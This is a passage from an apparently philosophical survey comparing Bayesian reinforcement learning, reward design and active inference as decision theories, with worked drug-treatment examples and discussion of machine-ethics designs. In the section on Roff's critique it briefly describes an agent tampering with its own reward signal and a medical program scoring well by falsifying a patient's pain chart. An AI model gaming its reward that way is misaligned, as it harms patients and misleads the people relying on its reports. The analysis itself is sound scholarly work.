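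Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the robot recognises when it arrives, but the other three look alike. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and the robot stays put if a move would take it off the end. At the start, the robot is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. If it moves east and doesn't see the goal, those probabilities become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such move they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot has probably been pushing against the east wall, so it should turn back.

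The belief state contains everything in the robot's past that bears on its future. It can therefore serve as the state of a new MDP, which Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, call the belief-MDP. Its Bellman equation is

V(b) = max over *a* of [ Σ b(s) × R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b′) ]

where b(s) is the probability of state *s*, *o* is an observation, and b′ is the belief that Bayes's rule gives after *a* and *o*. The first sum is the ordinary expected utility of a single act. The second is the value of choosing well later, averaged over what the agent may see. Nothing in the equation separates acts that change the world from acts that gather information, and Kaelbling and colleagues point out that most acts do both. A robot that drives into a wall has learned where the wall is.

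### Two tests in the drug case

Suppose the doctor can order a test that lowers the patient's welfare by 5 units and identifies his condition correctly 95 per cent of the time, whichever condition he has. She can repeat the test, and errors are independent from one test to the next. Delay does no harm, so γ = 1.

A single test does not seem worthwhile. If it points to condition 1, the probability of that condition rises to 0.95, and drug B has an expected utility of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1000 = 45, which is still below drug A's 70. The doctor would prescribe A whatever the result, so the test would only lower the patient's utility from 70 to 65.

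Two tests agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If they do, the condition they point to has a probability of 0.9025 / 0.905, or about 0.997, and the matching drug has an expected utility of about 97. If they disagree, the doctor is back at even odds and should give drug A. The plan "test twice, treat if the results agree, otherwise give A" has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Utility, less 10 for the tests | Product |
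| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both tests right, patient cured | 0.9025 | 90 | 81.225 |
| Both tests wrong, patient dies | 0.0025 | −1010 | −2.525 |
| Tests disagree, drug A brings relief | 0.0950 | 60 | 5.700 |
| Expected utility of the plan | | | 84.4 |

This is the same calculation as for a single drug, except that the doctor now applies it to a whole plan, including what she'll do after each result. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected utility given the agent's prior, counting what the agent will learn along the way. The Bellman equation gives the same answer by working backwards from the last decision. After one result, a second test is worth 0.905 × 96.96 + 0.095 × 70 − 5 = 89.4, compared with 70 for stopping. Subtracting 5 for the first test leaves 84.4.

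If the doctor may keep testing after a disagreement, she should continue until one condition has two more results in its favour than the other. This brings the expected utility to 85.9, still below the 100 she could achieve if she knew the condition. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that a Bayes-optimal policy generally does worse than the best policy for an agent who knows the true model, because learning may take extra actions.

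The plan is optimal by the doctor's own probabilities. If the tests are really right only 80 per cent of the time, the same plan is worth 36.4, much less than drug A. If the second test is wrong whenever the first is, the plan is worth 35.

### Why the agent needs no curiosity

The doctor gets no reward for learning itself. Two tests are worth ordering because they raise the expected result of treatment from 70 to 94.4, with only 10 deducted for the tests. But she has to look far enough ahead to see this. If she only considers whether one more test would improve her next prescription, she will never order the first test.

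Programmers often give learning agents an added reward for information, partly because it is hard for a program to discover a long chain of useful steps by itself. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, explain the drawback, which is that the bonus changes which policy is best. After two agreeing tests, a third can add at most 3 points to the expected result and costs 5. A doctor with a large enough bonus for certainty would order it anyway. Beck and colleagues observe that optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that affects future rewards. A robot cook that has to find the stove in a strange kitchen has no use for a study of the pictures on the wall. (Active inference, by contrast, counts information gain in the quantity that the agent minimises.)

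Another shortcut is posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were true. Beck and colleagues object that such an agent explores only with policies designed for someone who already knows the situation. In the drug case, a doctor who acted as if she knew the condition would see no point in a test and would prescribe B or C, at an expected utility of −450.

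### Learning how the world works

In the drug case, the doctor knows how reliable the test is and what each drug does in each condition, but an agent may be unsure of these things. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues model this uncertainty with a Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose states, called hyper-states, pair the ordinary state with the agent's beliefs about the unknown probabilities. If there are only a few possible outcomes, the agent can store its beliefs as counts. It estimates an outcome's probability as its count divided by the total, and adds one to the count whenever that outcome occurs. Beck and colleagues allow the beliefs to cover unknown rewards as well.

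Suppose a standard ointment cures 55 per cent of patients and nobody has tried a new one. The doctor starts with counts of one cure and one failure for the new ointment, so she estimates its cure rate at 0.5. If she has only one patient, she should use the standard ointment. If she has two, treated one after the other, using the standard ointment on both gives 1.10 expected cures. If she instead tries the new one on the first patient and it cures him, the counts become two and one, and the new ointment has a 0.667 chance of curing the second patient. If it fails, she goes back to the standard one. This plan gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108 expected cures, so she should experiment. The case for experimenting gets stronger with more patients, which matches Beck and colleagues' general point that an agent with more time ahead has more reason to explore.

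The plan lowers the first patient's chance of a cure by 0.05 to raise the second's by 0.058. A utilitarian will approve, but the first patient may not, and his consent doesn't affect the calculation unless the reward includes it.

The agent's possible beliefs multiply with every step, so researchers can compute Bayes-optimal policies exactly only in very simple problems. For other problems, they train programs to approximate these policies. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, judge that methods based on Bayesian inference suit this purpose well but are complex to implement and often unstable in training.

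### What it takes for reward to measure moral value

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If this "reward hypothesis" is true, moral goals fit too. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what it requires. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. They prove that a reward can represent the ordering if and only if it satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth that they call temporal γ-indifference. The utility of a history that begins with step *t* and continues as *h* is then

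u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

so each step adds its own reward, and the discount factor can vary from step to step.

The four older axioms already exclude people who think that some goods are incomparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from this that a reward can encode only goals that don't involve incomparable or incommensurable goods. For example, a hospital ethics committee that thinks pain relief and confidentiality have no common measure could not express its view as a reward.

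With γ = 1, the fifth axiom requires the agent not to care which of two equally likely futures has an extra step put in front of it. Suppose a patient has an even chance of a good year or a bad one, and in one of the two cases must first spend a week in hospital. Under the axiom, it makes no difference which year the week comes before. Someone who thinks troubles weigh more when they pile up would put it before the good year. A utilitarian who simply adds up welfare has no such preference, so she can accept this assumption more easily than most people can.

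Discounting is a much bigger problem for her, because Eggleston's definition of act utilitarianism counts well-being in the distant future as much as well-being now. With a discount factor of 0.97 a year, one unit of welfare today outweighs 20 units a century from now. Discounting can also change which treatment is best in the drug case. If each test delays treatment by one step and γ is 0.9, the two-test plan is worth −5 − 4.5 + 0.81 × 94.4, or about 67, and the doctor should give drug A at once.

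An impartial agent can accept a discount factor that reflects the chance of the process ending. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the discounted sum equals the expected total reward when the process has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at each step. If the patient has a 10 per cent chance each day of leaving for good, and nothing is gained or lost afterwards, then γ = 0.9 is the probability that the patient stays another day. Designers also use a discount factor below one to keep the sum finite when the agent has no last step, or to give the agent a reason to hurry, as in Hoppmann and Scholz's example of a racing game where the only reward is 1 for reaching the finish. None of these reasons justifies caring less about later people. A utilitarian doesn't have to discount an endless future either, since Bowling and colleagues also allow γ = 1. They rank one policy at least as high as another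 if its expected running total is eventually at least as high and stays so. This rule gives no ranking for two policies whose totals keep overtaking each other.

### Is a reward maximiser a crude utilitarian?

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that reinforcement learning "smuggles in" a brute form of hedonistic act utilitarianism. In her view, the two have the same logic. Both judge a present act by the future value it leads to, rely on a signal that isn't itself moral (reward in one, pleasure or pain in the other), and treat maximising as both the goal and the method of choosing. She concludes that they share the same faults. For example, an agent that tampers with its own reward signal resembles someone who plugs into Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which supplies pleasant experiences in place of a real life.

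Roff is right that the agent maximises, but that doesn't make it utilitarian. Utilitarians count everyone's welfare equally, while a reward can be anything, such as points in a racing game. The drug case is utilitarian only because its numbers measure the welfare of everyone affected. Roff's example of act utilitarianism going wrong is a person who jumps a queue because it will benefit her, but that person is an egoist. An act utilitarian would also count the delay to everyone behind her.

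"Hedonistic" is no better supported, because the reward may just as well stand for health or satisfied desires as for pleasure. The comparison with the experience machine fits an agent whose reward is a reading on an instrument. A medical program that scores points for low pain ratings on a chart could do well by falsifying the chart. Falsifying it would gain the program nothing if its utilities depended on the patient's actual condition, but such a program is hard to build. Roff herself grants that the design of the reward is "a normative choice", which greatly weakens the "smuggles in" charge.

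A reward can also encode rules. In an MDP it depends on the action as well as the state, so a designer can attach a penalty of 200 to treating a patient without his consent, even if the treatment cures him. To encode a rule against breaking promises, the reward must also depend on what the agent has promised. Bowling and colleagues show that such a reward is possible in principle. Given any utility function over whole histories that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings. This reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and a limited agent may be unable to compute it.

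Absolute rules are harder to encode. A large enough gain outweighs any finite penalty, and an infinite penalty violates Continuity. If the designer makes the penalty very large, the agent becomes overly cautious. With a penalty of a million and a possible gain of 100, it will refuse any act with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the rule. Because penalties are summed over time, an agent that receives the same penalty for each lie will also tell one today to avoid telling two tomorrow, unless it discounts tomorrow by more than half. Many people who believe that lying is wrong would reject that trade.

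### Reasons in place of rewards

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) proposes a different design because of such limits. She argues that a moral agent built on rewards can follow a theory only if it can be restated in consequentialist terms, and that philosophers dispute whether every theory can be. The reward numbers also determine in advance how moral conflicts are resolved, without giving anyone direct control over the outcome. Agents that follow fixed rules avoid this, but she thinks they similarly commit their designers to a rule-based theory.

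Her own agent learns reasons. In her test world, a robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge while people stand in its way or fall into the river. A reasoning unit links the fact that someone is drowning to an obligation to rescue him, and someone's presence on the bridge to an obligation not to push him off. It also ranks the obligations in case they conflict. When the robot ignores a drowning man, a "moral judge" (a program in her prototype, but eventually people) identifies the reason it missed, and the robot adds that reason to its store. In simulations, the prototype learned reasons from this feedback and acted on the obligations it derived. One advantage over a reward is that an observer can see which reason the robot acted on and correct that reason alone.

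The design's weakness is its treatment of probability. Suppose that if the robot rushes across, it has a 0.9 chance of saving the swimmer and a 0.3 chance of knocking someone else in to drown, while if it waits, it has a 0.5 chance of saving the swimmer. An agent that counts lives equally will rush, because the expected net lives saved are 0.6 for rushing and 0.5 for waiting. If the chance of knocking someone in rises to 0.5, the figure for rushing falls to 0.4 and the agent will wait. A fixed ranking of the two obligations gives the same answer both times, although Dargasz says that people's intuitions shift with such probabilities. In the drug case, a doctor who always ranked "do not risk killing" above "cure" would, like one who follows maximin, refuse the matching drug even after two agreeing tests. Dargasz lists the neglect of consequences and their probabilities as one of the points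 in her framework that need scrutiny, and suggests that future work might use expected outcomes to help rank the reasons. An agent built that way would again need to know how good or bad each outcome is.

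## Active inference and how it differs from expected-utility maximisation

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that grew out of neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain. An agent uses a model of its world to work out what is probably happening, and acts so that its observations come close to the ones it prefers. Researchers use the theory to explain human and animal behaviour and to design robots. It deals with the same problems as Bayesian reinforcement learning, usually POMDPs, but the agent minimises expected free energy instead of maximising expected utility. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, trace this to a difference in purpose, since reinforcement learning starts from the principle that an agent should maximise reward, while active inference starts from a description of systems that maintain themselves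 over time.

### Variational and expected free energy

Active inference relies on a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) × ln( Q(x) / P(x) )

The divergence is zero if Q and P are the same, and large if Q gives a lot of probability to outcomes that are very unlikely under P. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the divergence is measured in nats. Seeing how a fair coin landed gives ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of information.

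Variational free energy is about perception. Suppose an agent has made an observation *o* and is considering a belief Q about the hidden state *s*. In the form that Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) give in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, the free energy of this belief is

F = D(Q(s) ‖ P(s)) − Σ Q(s) × ln P(o | s)

The divergence grows as the belief moves away from the prior, and the sum rises as the belief explains the observation better. The agent adopts the belief with the lowest F. In the drug case, suppose the test that is right 95 per cent of the time points to condition 1. If the doctor stays at even odds, F is 1.52. If she raises the probability of condition 1 to 0.95, as Bayes's rule requires, F falls to its minimum of 0.69. Exact updating is often too slow, so active inference agents usually search a restricted set of beliefs for a good approximation.

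Expected free energy is about action. Before acting, the agent needs a prediction Q(o | a) of what it will observe if it does *a*, and a preference distribution C(o), which gives high probability to the observations it wants. The expected free energy of the act is

G(a) = D(Q(o | a) ‖ C(o)) + Σ Q(s | a) × H[P(o | s)]

The divergence, called risk here, measures how far the agent's predictions are from its preferences. The sum, called ambiguity, measures how uncertain the observation would still be if the agent knew the state. H is entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is 0 for a certain outcome and 0.69 nats for a fair coin. The doctor's test has an ambiguity of 0.20 nats, and a test that was right only half the time would have 0.69.

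Researchers also write the same quantity another way:

G(a) = −Σ Q(o | a) × ln C(o) − I(a)

The sum Σ Q(o | a) × ln C(o) is called pragmatic value, and it is high when the agent expects observations it prefers. I(a) is the information gain, which is how much the agent expects the observation to reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, shows that the two forms are equal. Ambiguity is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the information gain. Risk is minus the sum of that entropy and the pragmatic value. Adding ambiguity and risk cancels the entropy and leaves the second form. For the doctor's test, the information gain is 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49 nats.

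Some versions measure risk over hidden states instead of observations, and they don't always agree with the formulas above. Champion and colleagues tried to derive four formulas from the literature from a single definition. They could derive all four from one candidate, but nobody had justified that definition, and it rules out many preferences an agent might have over observations. Another candidate has a justification, but they could recover only two of the formulas from it, and pragmatic value plus information gain was not one of them.

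### Preferences in place of utilities

An expected-utility agent has a utility for each outcome, while an active inference agent has a preference probability. Da Costa and colleagues turn rewards into preferences with a formula from physics:

C(o) = exp(β × R(o)) / Z

R(o) is the reward, β is a positive number, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives ln C(o) = β × R(o) − ln Z, so pragmatic value is β times the expected reward, minus the constant ln Z. If the agent ignored information gain, it would maximise expected utility. The rewards can measure welfare, as in the drug case, or represent the agent's own preferences.

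A preference probability expresses how much an agent wants an outcome, so a doctor may give a cure a preference probability of 0.99 and still think it unlikely. Champion and colleagues complain that writers on active inference often use one symbol for both the observations an agent prefers and those its model predicts. They show that this leads to inconsistencies, and they use a separate distribution for each.

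The number β has no counterpart in expected utility theory. With the drug-case utilities and β = 1, the doctor gives a cure a preference probability about ten trillion times that of partial relief, because e³⁰ is about 10¹³. With β = 0.01, the ratio is 1.35. An expected-utility agent would choose the same drug in both cases, since multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change how the drugs rank. An active inference agent might choose differently, because β multiplies the reward but not the information gain.

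### Preferring a coin toss to either result

Suppose an agent will see one of two outcomes and prefers them equally, so that C gives each a probability of 0.5. If an act makes one outcome certain, the divergence is 1 × ln(1 / 0.5) = ln 2, or 0.69. If an act makes both outcomes equally likely, the prediction matches the preferences and the divergence is 0. With no ambiguity, these divergences are also the expected free energies. The agent therefore prefers the act with even odds to an act that makes either outcome certain, while an expected-utility agent is indifferent between these acts.

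Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so an even mix of two prospects always scores halfway between them. Expected free energy is not linear, so an agent that minimises it violates the Independence axiom. Epstein and Segal's theory of fair lotteries also violates it, and under both theories a doctor with one dose for Ann and Bob would toss a coin. But the active inference doctor's reason has nothing to do with fairness, since she would also toss a coin between a red tablet and a blue one if they were equally good and her model treated the colours as different outcomes. She would give up as much as 0.69 units of her patient's welfare to toss the coin if β = 1, and as much as 69 if β = 0.01. If her model didn't distinguish the colours, she would give up nothing, so her choice depends on how finely she describes outcomes that matter equally.

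Da Costa and colleagues describe this taste for varied outcomes as keeping options open. That is an odd description of the coin toss, because the agent can't choose how the coin lands, just as a patient whose treatment is decided by a coin toss can't choose between treatments.

### When active inference maximises reward

If the agent can see the state, its expected free energy is −β × (expected reward) − (entropy of the predicted states), plus a constant. As β grows, the reward term dominates. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit, every action sequence that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest expected reward, the agent picks the one with the most varied outcomes. They extend the result to hidden states, provided the agent updates its beliefs exactly.

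They also describe the limit in words, as choosing the actions that put most probability on the best states. In the drug case, that would mean prescribing B or C, which have an even chance of a cure, instead of A, which has none. The proof doesn't support this reading, because it finds the agent's choice for each value of β before letting β grow. The agent minimises its score, and for any large β, drug A scores about −70β and drug B about 450β, so it prescribes A.

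The results for longer plans depend on how the agent plans. In the standard scheme, it gives each fixed sequence of actions a weight of exp(−G), adds up the weights of sequences that begin with the same action, and takes the first action with the highest total. Da Costa and colleagues show that, in the limit, this maximises reward one step ahead but not generally over longer horizons, because the totals include later actions that the agent would not choose when the time came. A fixed sequence also can't adapt to what the agent observes. In the drug case, "test, test, then A" is worth 60 and "test, test, then B" is worth −460, so with a large β the doctor gives drug A at once, which is worth 70, and misses the plan of treating according to the test results, which is worth 84.4.

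A later version, called sophisticated inference, fixes this. The agent calculates the expected free energy of each action assuming that, whatever it then observes, its later actions will also minimise expected free energy. When its preferences have the exponential form and β goes to infinity, this amounts to working backward through the Bellman equation, so the agent maximises reward over any finite number of steps. The proof also requires the agent to know the rewards and transition probabilities and to update its beliefs exactly. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that practical versions generally don't update exactly.

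### Information gain as a bonus

With a finite β, information gain can change what the agent does. Wei asks whether this brings the agent closer to the Bayes-optimal policy, which already values information for the reward it will lead to, and compares that policy with two simpler agents. An "open-loop" agent plans as if it will never observe anything again, although it updates its beliefs after each step. A standard active inference agent plans in the same way but adds information gain to its reward, which partly makes up for ignoring future observations in its plan.

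Wei proves an upper limit on how much reward each of the simpler agents can lose compared with the Bayes-optimal policy. The limit is lower for active inference, but this doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, and the difference between the limits may be small. In his formula, the largest part of the limit grows with expected information gain, and the bonus removes a fraction (1 − γ) / (γ × R_max) of that part, where R_max is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 10, the fraction is about 1 per cent.

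The assumptions are demanding too. The preferences must make reward matter more than information along the optimal path, and the active inference agent must, on average, agree with the optimal choices at least as much as the open-loop agent does. Every relevant act must provide at least 2 nats of information. A doctor working out which of two conditions a patient has can gain at most 0.69 nats, so the theorem doesn't cover the drug case. One observation can provide 2 nats only if the hidden state has at least eight possible values.

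Wei warns of the opposite problem in sophisticated inference, where the agent may collect too much information at the expense of its task. The agent already foresees that it will learn and use what it learns, so a bonus for information counts the same benefit twice. The weight on information relative to reward is 1/β (Wei writes λ for β), so the designer has to set β high enough that reward outweighs the information bonus.

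Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, argue that the weight on information gain needs no tuning. A ρ-POMDP is a POMDP in which the agent also earns reward for the state of its beliefs. Cooper and Velasquez prove that minimising expected free energy recursively gives the same policy as solving a ρ-POMDP in which the reward for each observation is its information gain in nats, with a weight of exactly 1, minus a penalty for making the observation. The proof covers undiscounted problems in which the agent makes observations and then commits to a final act. They extend it to problems in which the agent also moves around, as long as neither moving nor observing changes the hidden state. This condition allows scans but excludes biopsies, which remove tissue.

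They tested the agent against a planner that looked equally far ahead but had no bonus, and against a planner whose bonus they tuned to each task. In the tiger task, the agent could listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. In the diagnosis task, it had two kinds of test to distinguish four conditions, with a reward of 10 for a correct diagnosis, −50 for a wrong one and −1 for each test. In the bandit task, it could inspect four arms before pulling one. The testbed was a choice between two states, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each agent played 5,000 episodes of each task. The table gives success rates and average rewards.

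| Task | No bonus | Active inference (weight 1) | Tuned bonus (weight 20 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiger | 99.5%, +5.15 | 99.5%, +5.23 | 99.4%, +5.19 |
| Diagnosis | 89.2%, −2.37 | 97.1%, −1.50 | 99.3%, −3.63 |
| Bandit | 69.6%, +5.65 | 87.3%, +6.27 | 99.8%, +3.78 |
| Two-state testbed | 90.5%, +0.49 | 97.1%, +0.39 | 99.9%, −0.40 |

On a larger task, finding a hidden target among 64 tiles, the planner without a bonus succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time and active inference 66.5 per cent.

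Active inference earned more reward than the planner in the diagnosis and bandit tasks, although the planner's only objective was to maximise reward. It could do so because the planner looked only three steps ahead in the diagnosis task and two in the bandit task. If the planner had looked far enough ahead, it would have been Bayes-optimal, and no agent could have had a higher expected reward. The bonus compensates for not planning further ahead. The comparison with the tuned bonus is less informative, because Cooper and Velasquez tuned that bonus for success rate and then compared rewards.

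In the testbed, active inference made too many observations. It averaged 5.55 per episode against the planner's 3.22 and was right more often, but the extra observations lowered the reward by more than the added accuracy raised it. At even odds, one observation there yields 0.13 nats and carries a penalty of only 0.1, so the information bonus alone outweighs the penalty. In another task, inspecting eight components for faults, active inference raised accuracy from 73.0 to 87.9 per cent but lowered the average reward from −17.85 to −20.60. Cooper and Velasquez also generated 100 random two-state problems. A weight of 1 came close to the best possible weight in 9 per cent of them when the agent looked one step ahead, and in 32 per cent when it looked three steps ahead. These low rates count against their claim that the weight works "out of the box".

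### The fixed weight in the drug case

Information gain may have a fixed weight in nats, but rewards are measured in other units. Suppose the doctor looks only one step ahead and follows Cooper and Velasquez's formula, in which the value of a test is its information gain, minus the loss from running it, plus the expected value of the best choice afterwards. One test yields 0.49 nats and reduces welfare by 5 units, and she would give drug A whatever the result. The test is worth 0.49 − 5 + 70 = 65.49. Giving drug A at once is worth 70, so she declines the test.

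If all the utilities are divided by 100, drug A is worth 0.70 and the test lowers utility by 0.05, but the test still yields 0.49 nats. Its value is now 0.49 − 0.05 + 0.70 = 1.14, so the doctor orders it. The change of scale would not affect an expected-utility agent's choice, but it may change an active inference doctor's course of treatment, even though the facts and the patient's welfare are the same.

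| Utilities divided by | What the doctor does, looking one step ahead | Expected welfare on the original scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives drug A at once | 70 |
| 100 | Tests until one condition is two results ahead | 85.9 |
| 1,000 | Tests until one condition is three results ahead | 83.2 |
| 1,000,000 | Tests until one condition is five results ahead | 72.2 |

When she divides by 100, her policy is Bayes-optimal, even though she looks only one step ahead. An expected-utility doctor who also looks only one step ahead gives drug A at once, on any scale, and gets 70. Any divisor between about 11 and 500 works equally well, which supports Cooper and Velasquez's observation that the exact weight often matters little. But someone still has to choose a divisor in that range, which requires knowing roughly how much the information is worth.

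On the original scale, she follows the Bayes-optimal policy if she can look far enough ahead. All the tests together can yield at most 0.69 nats, so the bonus can outweigh a welfare difference of at most 0.69 units, which is too little to change her choice.

Cooper and Velasquez say they avoid hidden tuning by putting rewards directly into the formula instead of converting them into preference probabilities. In effect, this sets β to 1 in whatever units the rewards have. The theory doesn't explain why a reward of 10 for a correct diagnosis should count as 10 nats. A designer who halves every reward doubles the weight of information relative to reward, as Wei's formula predicts.

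### Does active inference include expected utility?

Some supporters of active inference make a stronger claim, that expected utility theory is a special case of it. In the words of one paper, active inference "englobes the principles of expected utility theory". Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, calls this the subsumption thesis. The case for it is that removing ambiguity and information gain from expected free energy leaves expected utility, which is how Da Costa and colleagues present the relation.

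Kuhn tests the thesis on two versions of a T-maze that supporters had used to argue that active inference does better. An agent starts at the centre and has two moves. One arm holds a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 1, and a cue at the bottom shows which is which. In one version, the agent can't leave an arm after entering it. Noor Sajid and colleagues had argued that an expected-utility agent ignores the cue and so performs badly. Kuhn replies that the agent only has to compare the two plans. Guessing has an expected utility of 0, and visiting the cue and then the rewarded arm has a utility of 1, so it visits the cue. This is the same reasoning as in the two-test plan. Kuhn is clearly right, because an agent that ignores the cue fails to maximise expected utility.

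In the other version, the agent can leave an arm and correct a wrong guess. A right guess earns 2 over the two moves, while a wrong one loses 1 and then gains 1. Guessing therefore gives an even chance of 2 or 0, and using the cue gives 1 for certain. An agent whose utility equals its reward is indifferent between them, which supporters of active inference consider a defect. Kuhn points out that the agent prefers the cue if its utility rises more and more slowly with reward, like the square root in Broome's example of hours spent on philosophy. A utilitarian whose rewards measure welfare might also say that indifference is right, since both plans have the same expected welfare.

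In Kuhn's third example, a paraglider chooses between two mountains. She has a 0.6 chance of reaching a height of 1 kilometre on the lower one and a 0.4 chance of reaching 1.5 kilometres on the higher one. If she fails, she ends up in a chasm, with a reward of 0. Both mountains have an expected height of 0.6 kilometres and an entropy of 0.67 nats, so an active inference agent with β = 1 and height as its reward is indifferent. A cautious expected-utility agent whose utility is the square root of height prefers the lower mountain (expected utility 0.6 against 0.49), while a bold one whose utility is the square of height prefers the higher (0.9 against 0.6).

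A supporter of active inference could reply by putting the square root of height into the preference distribution, so that its agent also chooses the lower mountain. Kuhn considers this but doubts that utilities specific to each agent fit the physical outlook behind the theory. The formulas do allow such utilities, so the paraglider example is an objection only to versions in which preferences must follow a given reward. But the example shows that active inference needs the same utilities as an input, so it can't replace a theory of what the agent wants.

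The coin toss is a harder case for the thesis because, for any finite β, active inference ranks some prospects in a way that no utility function over the outcomes can reproduce. Supporters can recover expected utility by making β very large, but this removes the feature that made the theory different.

One can also argue the reverse, that expected utility theory includes active inference, by counting what the agent learns as part of the outcome. An agent that sees a coin land gains 0.69 nats, and an agent that sees what it already knew would happen gains nothing, so the toss leads to better outcomes and preferring it no longer violates Independence. Harsanyi's defenders did the same when they counted Bob's unfair treatment as part of the outcome. In both cases, the drawback is that the value of an outcome now depends on what else might have happened. If outcomes are redescribed in this way,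 either theory can imitate the other, so it is much less interesting to ask which includes the other.

### Utility maximisers with limited information

Kuhn also tries to derive active inference from expected utility by way of information-theoretic bounded rationality, a theory of agents that maximise utility but can process only a limited amount of information. Such an agent starts with a default distribution P₀ and pays a price for departing from it. It chooses the distribution Q that maximises

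Σ Q(x) × U(x) − (1/β) × D(Q ‖ P₀)

and the solution is proportional to P₀(x) × exp(β × U(x)). Suppose that a doctor in a hurry would pick each of the three drugs equally often, and let U be the expected utility of each drug. If β is 0.001, thinking is expensive and she prescribes drug A with a probability of only 0.46. If β is 0.01, the probability rises to 0.99. As β grows, she becomes an ordinary maximiser of expected utility.

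Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, warn that researchers use "free energy" both for this trade-off and for the quantity in active inference. The formulas look alike, but the trade-off weighs utility against a penalty for departing from a default, while variational free energy measures how badly a belief fits a model and an observation.

Kuhn applies the trade-off to outcomes instead of acts. For each act, the agent starts with the outcomes it predicts and shifts probability towards the better ones. Kuhn takes the shifted distribution as the agent's preference distribution, assumes it is the same for every act, and substitutes it back into the formula. The agent then minimises the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes. This divergence equals expected free energy when the agent can see the state. When the state is hidden,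 expected free energy also includes the ambiguity term, which the bounded agent's objective lacks.

Kuhn's result depends mostly on the assumption that the preference distribution is the same for every act. Without it, each act has its own shifted distribution, and the value of an act is (1/β) × ln Σ P(o | a) × exp(β × U(o)). For drug B with β = 1, this comes to 99.3, compared with 70 for drug A. The doctor would prescribe B because the penalty for turning an even chance of a cure into a certainty is only 0.69 nats, as if she could settle which condition the patient has by thinking about it. The result is better read as showing what a utility maximiser would have to assume to behave like an active inference agent than as deriving one theory from the other.

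### Active inference as machine ethics

In *NAEL* (Non-Anthropocentric Ethical Logic), Lerma and Peñaloza (2025) propose building ethical machines on active inference. Their agent first uses logical rules about obligations, other agents' points of view and degrees of belief to exclude acts that are wrong or too likely to be wrong. It then picks the remaining act with the lowest global expected free energy, which is the sum of the expected free energies of all the agents involved plus a term for uncertainty about the environment.

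Lerma and Peñaloza give the example of a machine that allocates water during a drought among two communities and a wildlife sanctuary. One plan gives the communities 70 and 30 per cent and the sanctuary nothing. Another gives each community 40 per cent and the sanctuary 20. The machine picks the second, more even plan if it has the lower global expected free energy, even if it conflicts with short-term obligations. Lerma and Peñaloza give no figures for the free energies, so the example illustrates the design without testing it. It is also unclear how binding the obligations are, since the logical rules should already have excluded any plan that breaks one.

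Free energy doesn't measure welfare, although summing it over all agents looks utilitarian. Lerma and Peñaloza aim to reduce harm and unpredictability together, but a predictable life can be miserable. They also let the machine adjust its preference distribution during the drought. If it assigned thirst a higher preference probability because thirst had become common, it would treat leaving people thirsty as less bad. They also suggest that a community may get lower priority if the data about it are uncertain. A utilitarian may discount a benefit that is unlikely to arrive, but won't give people less weight because their records are poor.

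Whether an active inference agent is a consequentialist depends partly on what counts as a consequence. What an agent learns is a result of its act, so a consequentialist could hold that knowledge is good in itself and accept the information bonus. She would find it harder to explain why only the acting agent's knowledge counts, or why the doctor should toss a coin between two tablets. The rules that exclude acts in advance in Lerma and Peñaloza's design aren't consequentialist, unless they are there only because following them has good results.

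Active inference also provides no criterion of rightness, because a theory of how systems maintain themselves doesn't imply that they ought to do so or that what they prefer is good. But a utilitarian could use expected free energy as a decision procedure. She would derive the preference distribution from everyone's welfare, choose β carefully, and use the information bonus in place of planning steps she has no time for. If she could plan every step, she would do at least as well without the bonus.

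## The cost of computing the best act

An agent who maximises expected utility has to predict each act's outcome and then search for the best act. Either task can take too long. Stenseke separates them by starting with an agent who has an oracle, an imaginary device that gives the value of any act's outcome in a single step. This agent only needs to search.

### Searching with an oracle

If the agent can do only one of *n* acts, finding the best one is easy. She gets the value of each act in turn and keeps track of the best so far. Stenseke's program for this takes 3 + 5*n* steps, so twice as many acts take about twice as long. The search is still easy with several kinds of value, such as pleasure and fairness, if she can add them up. With ten acts and three kinds of value, she needs 30 answers from the oracle.

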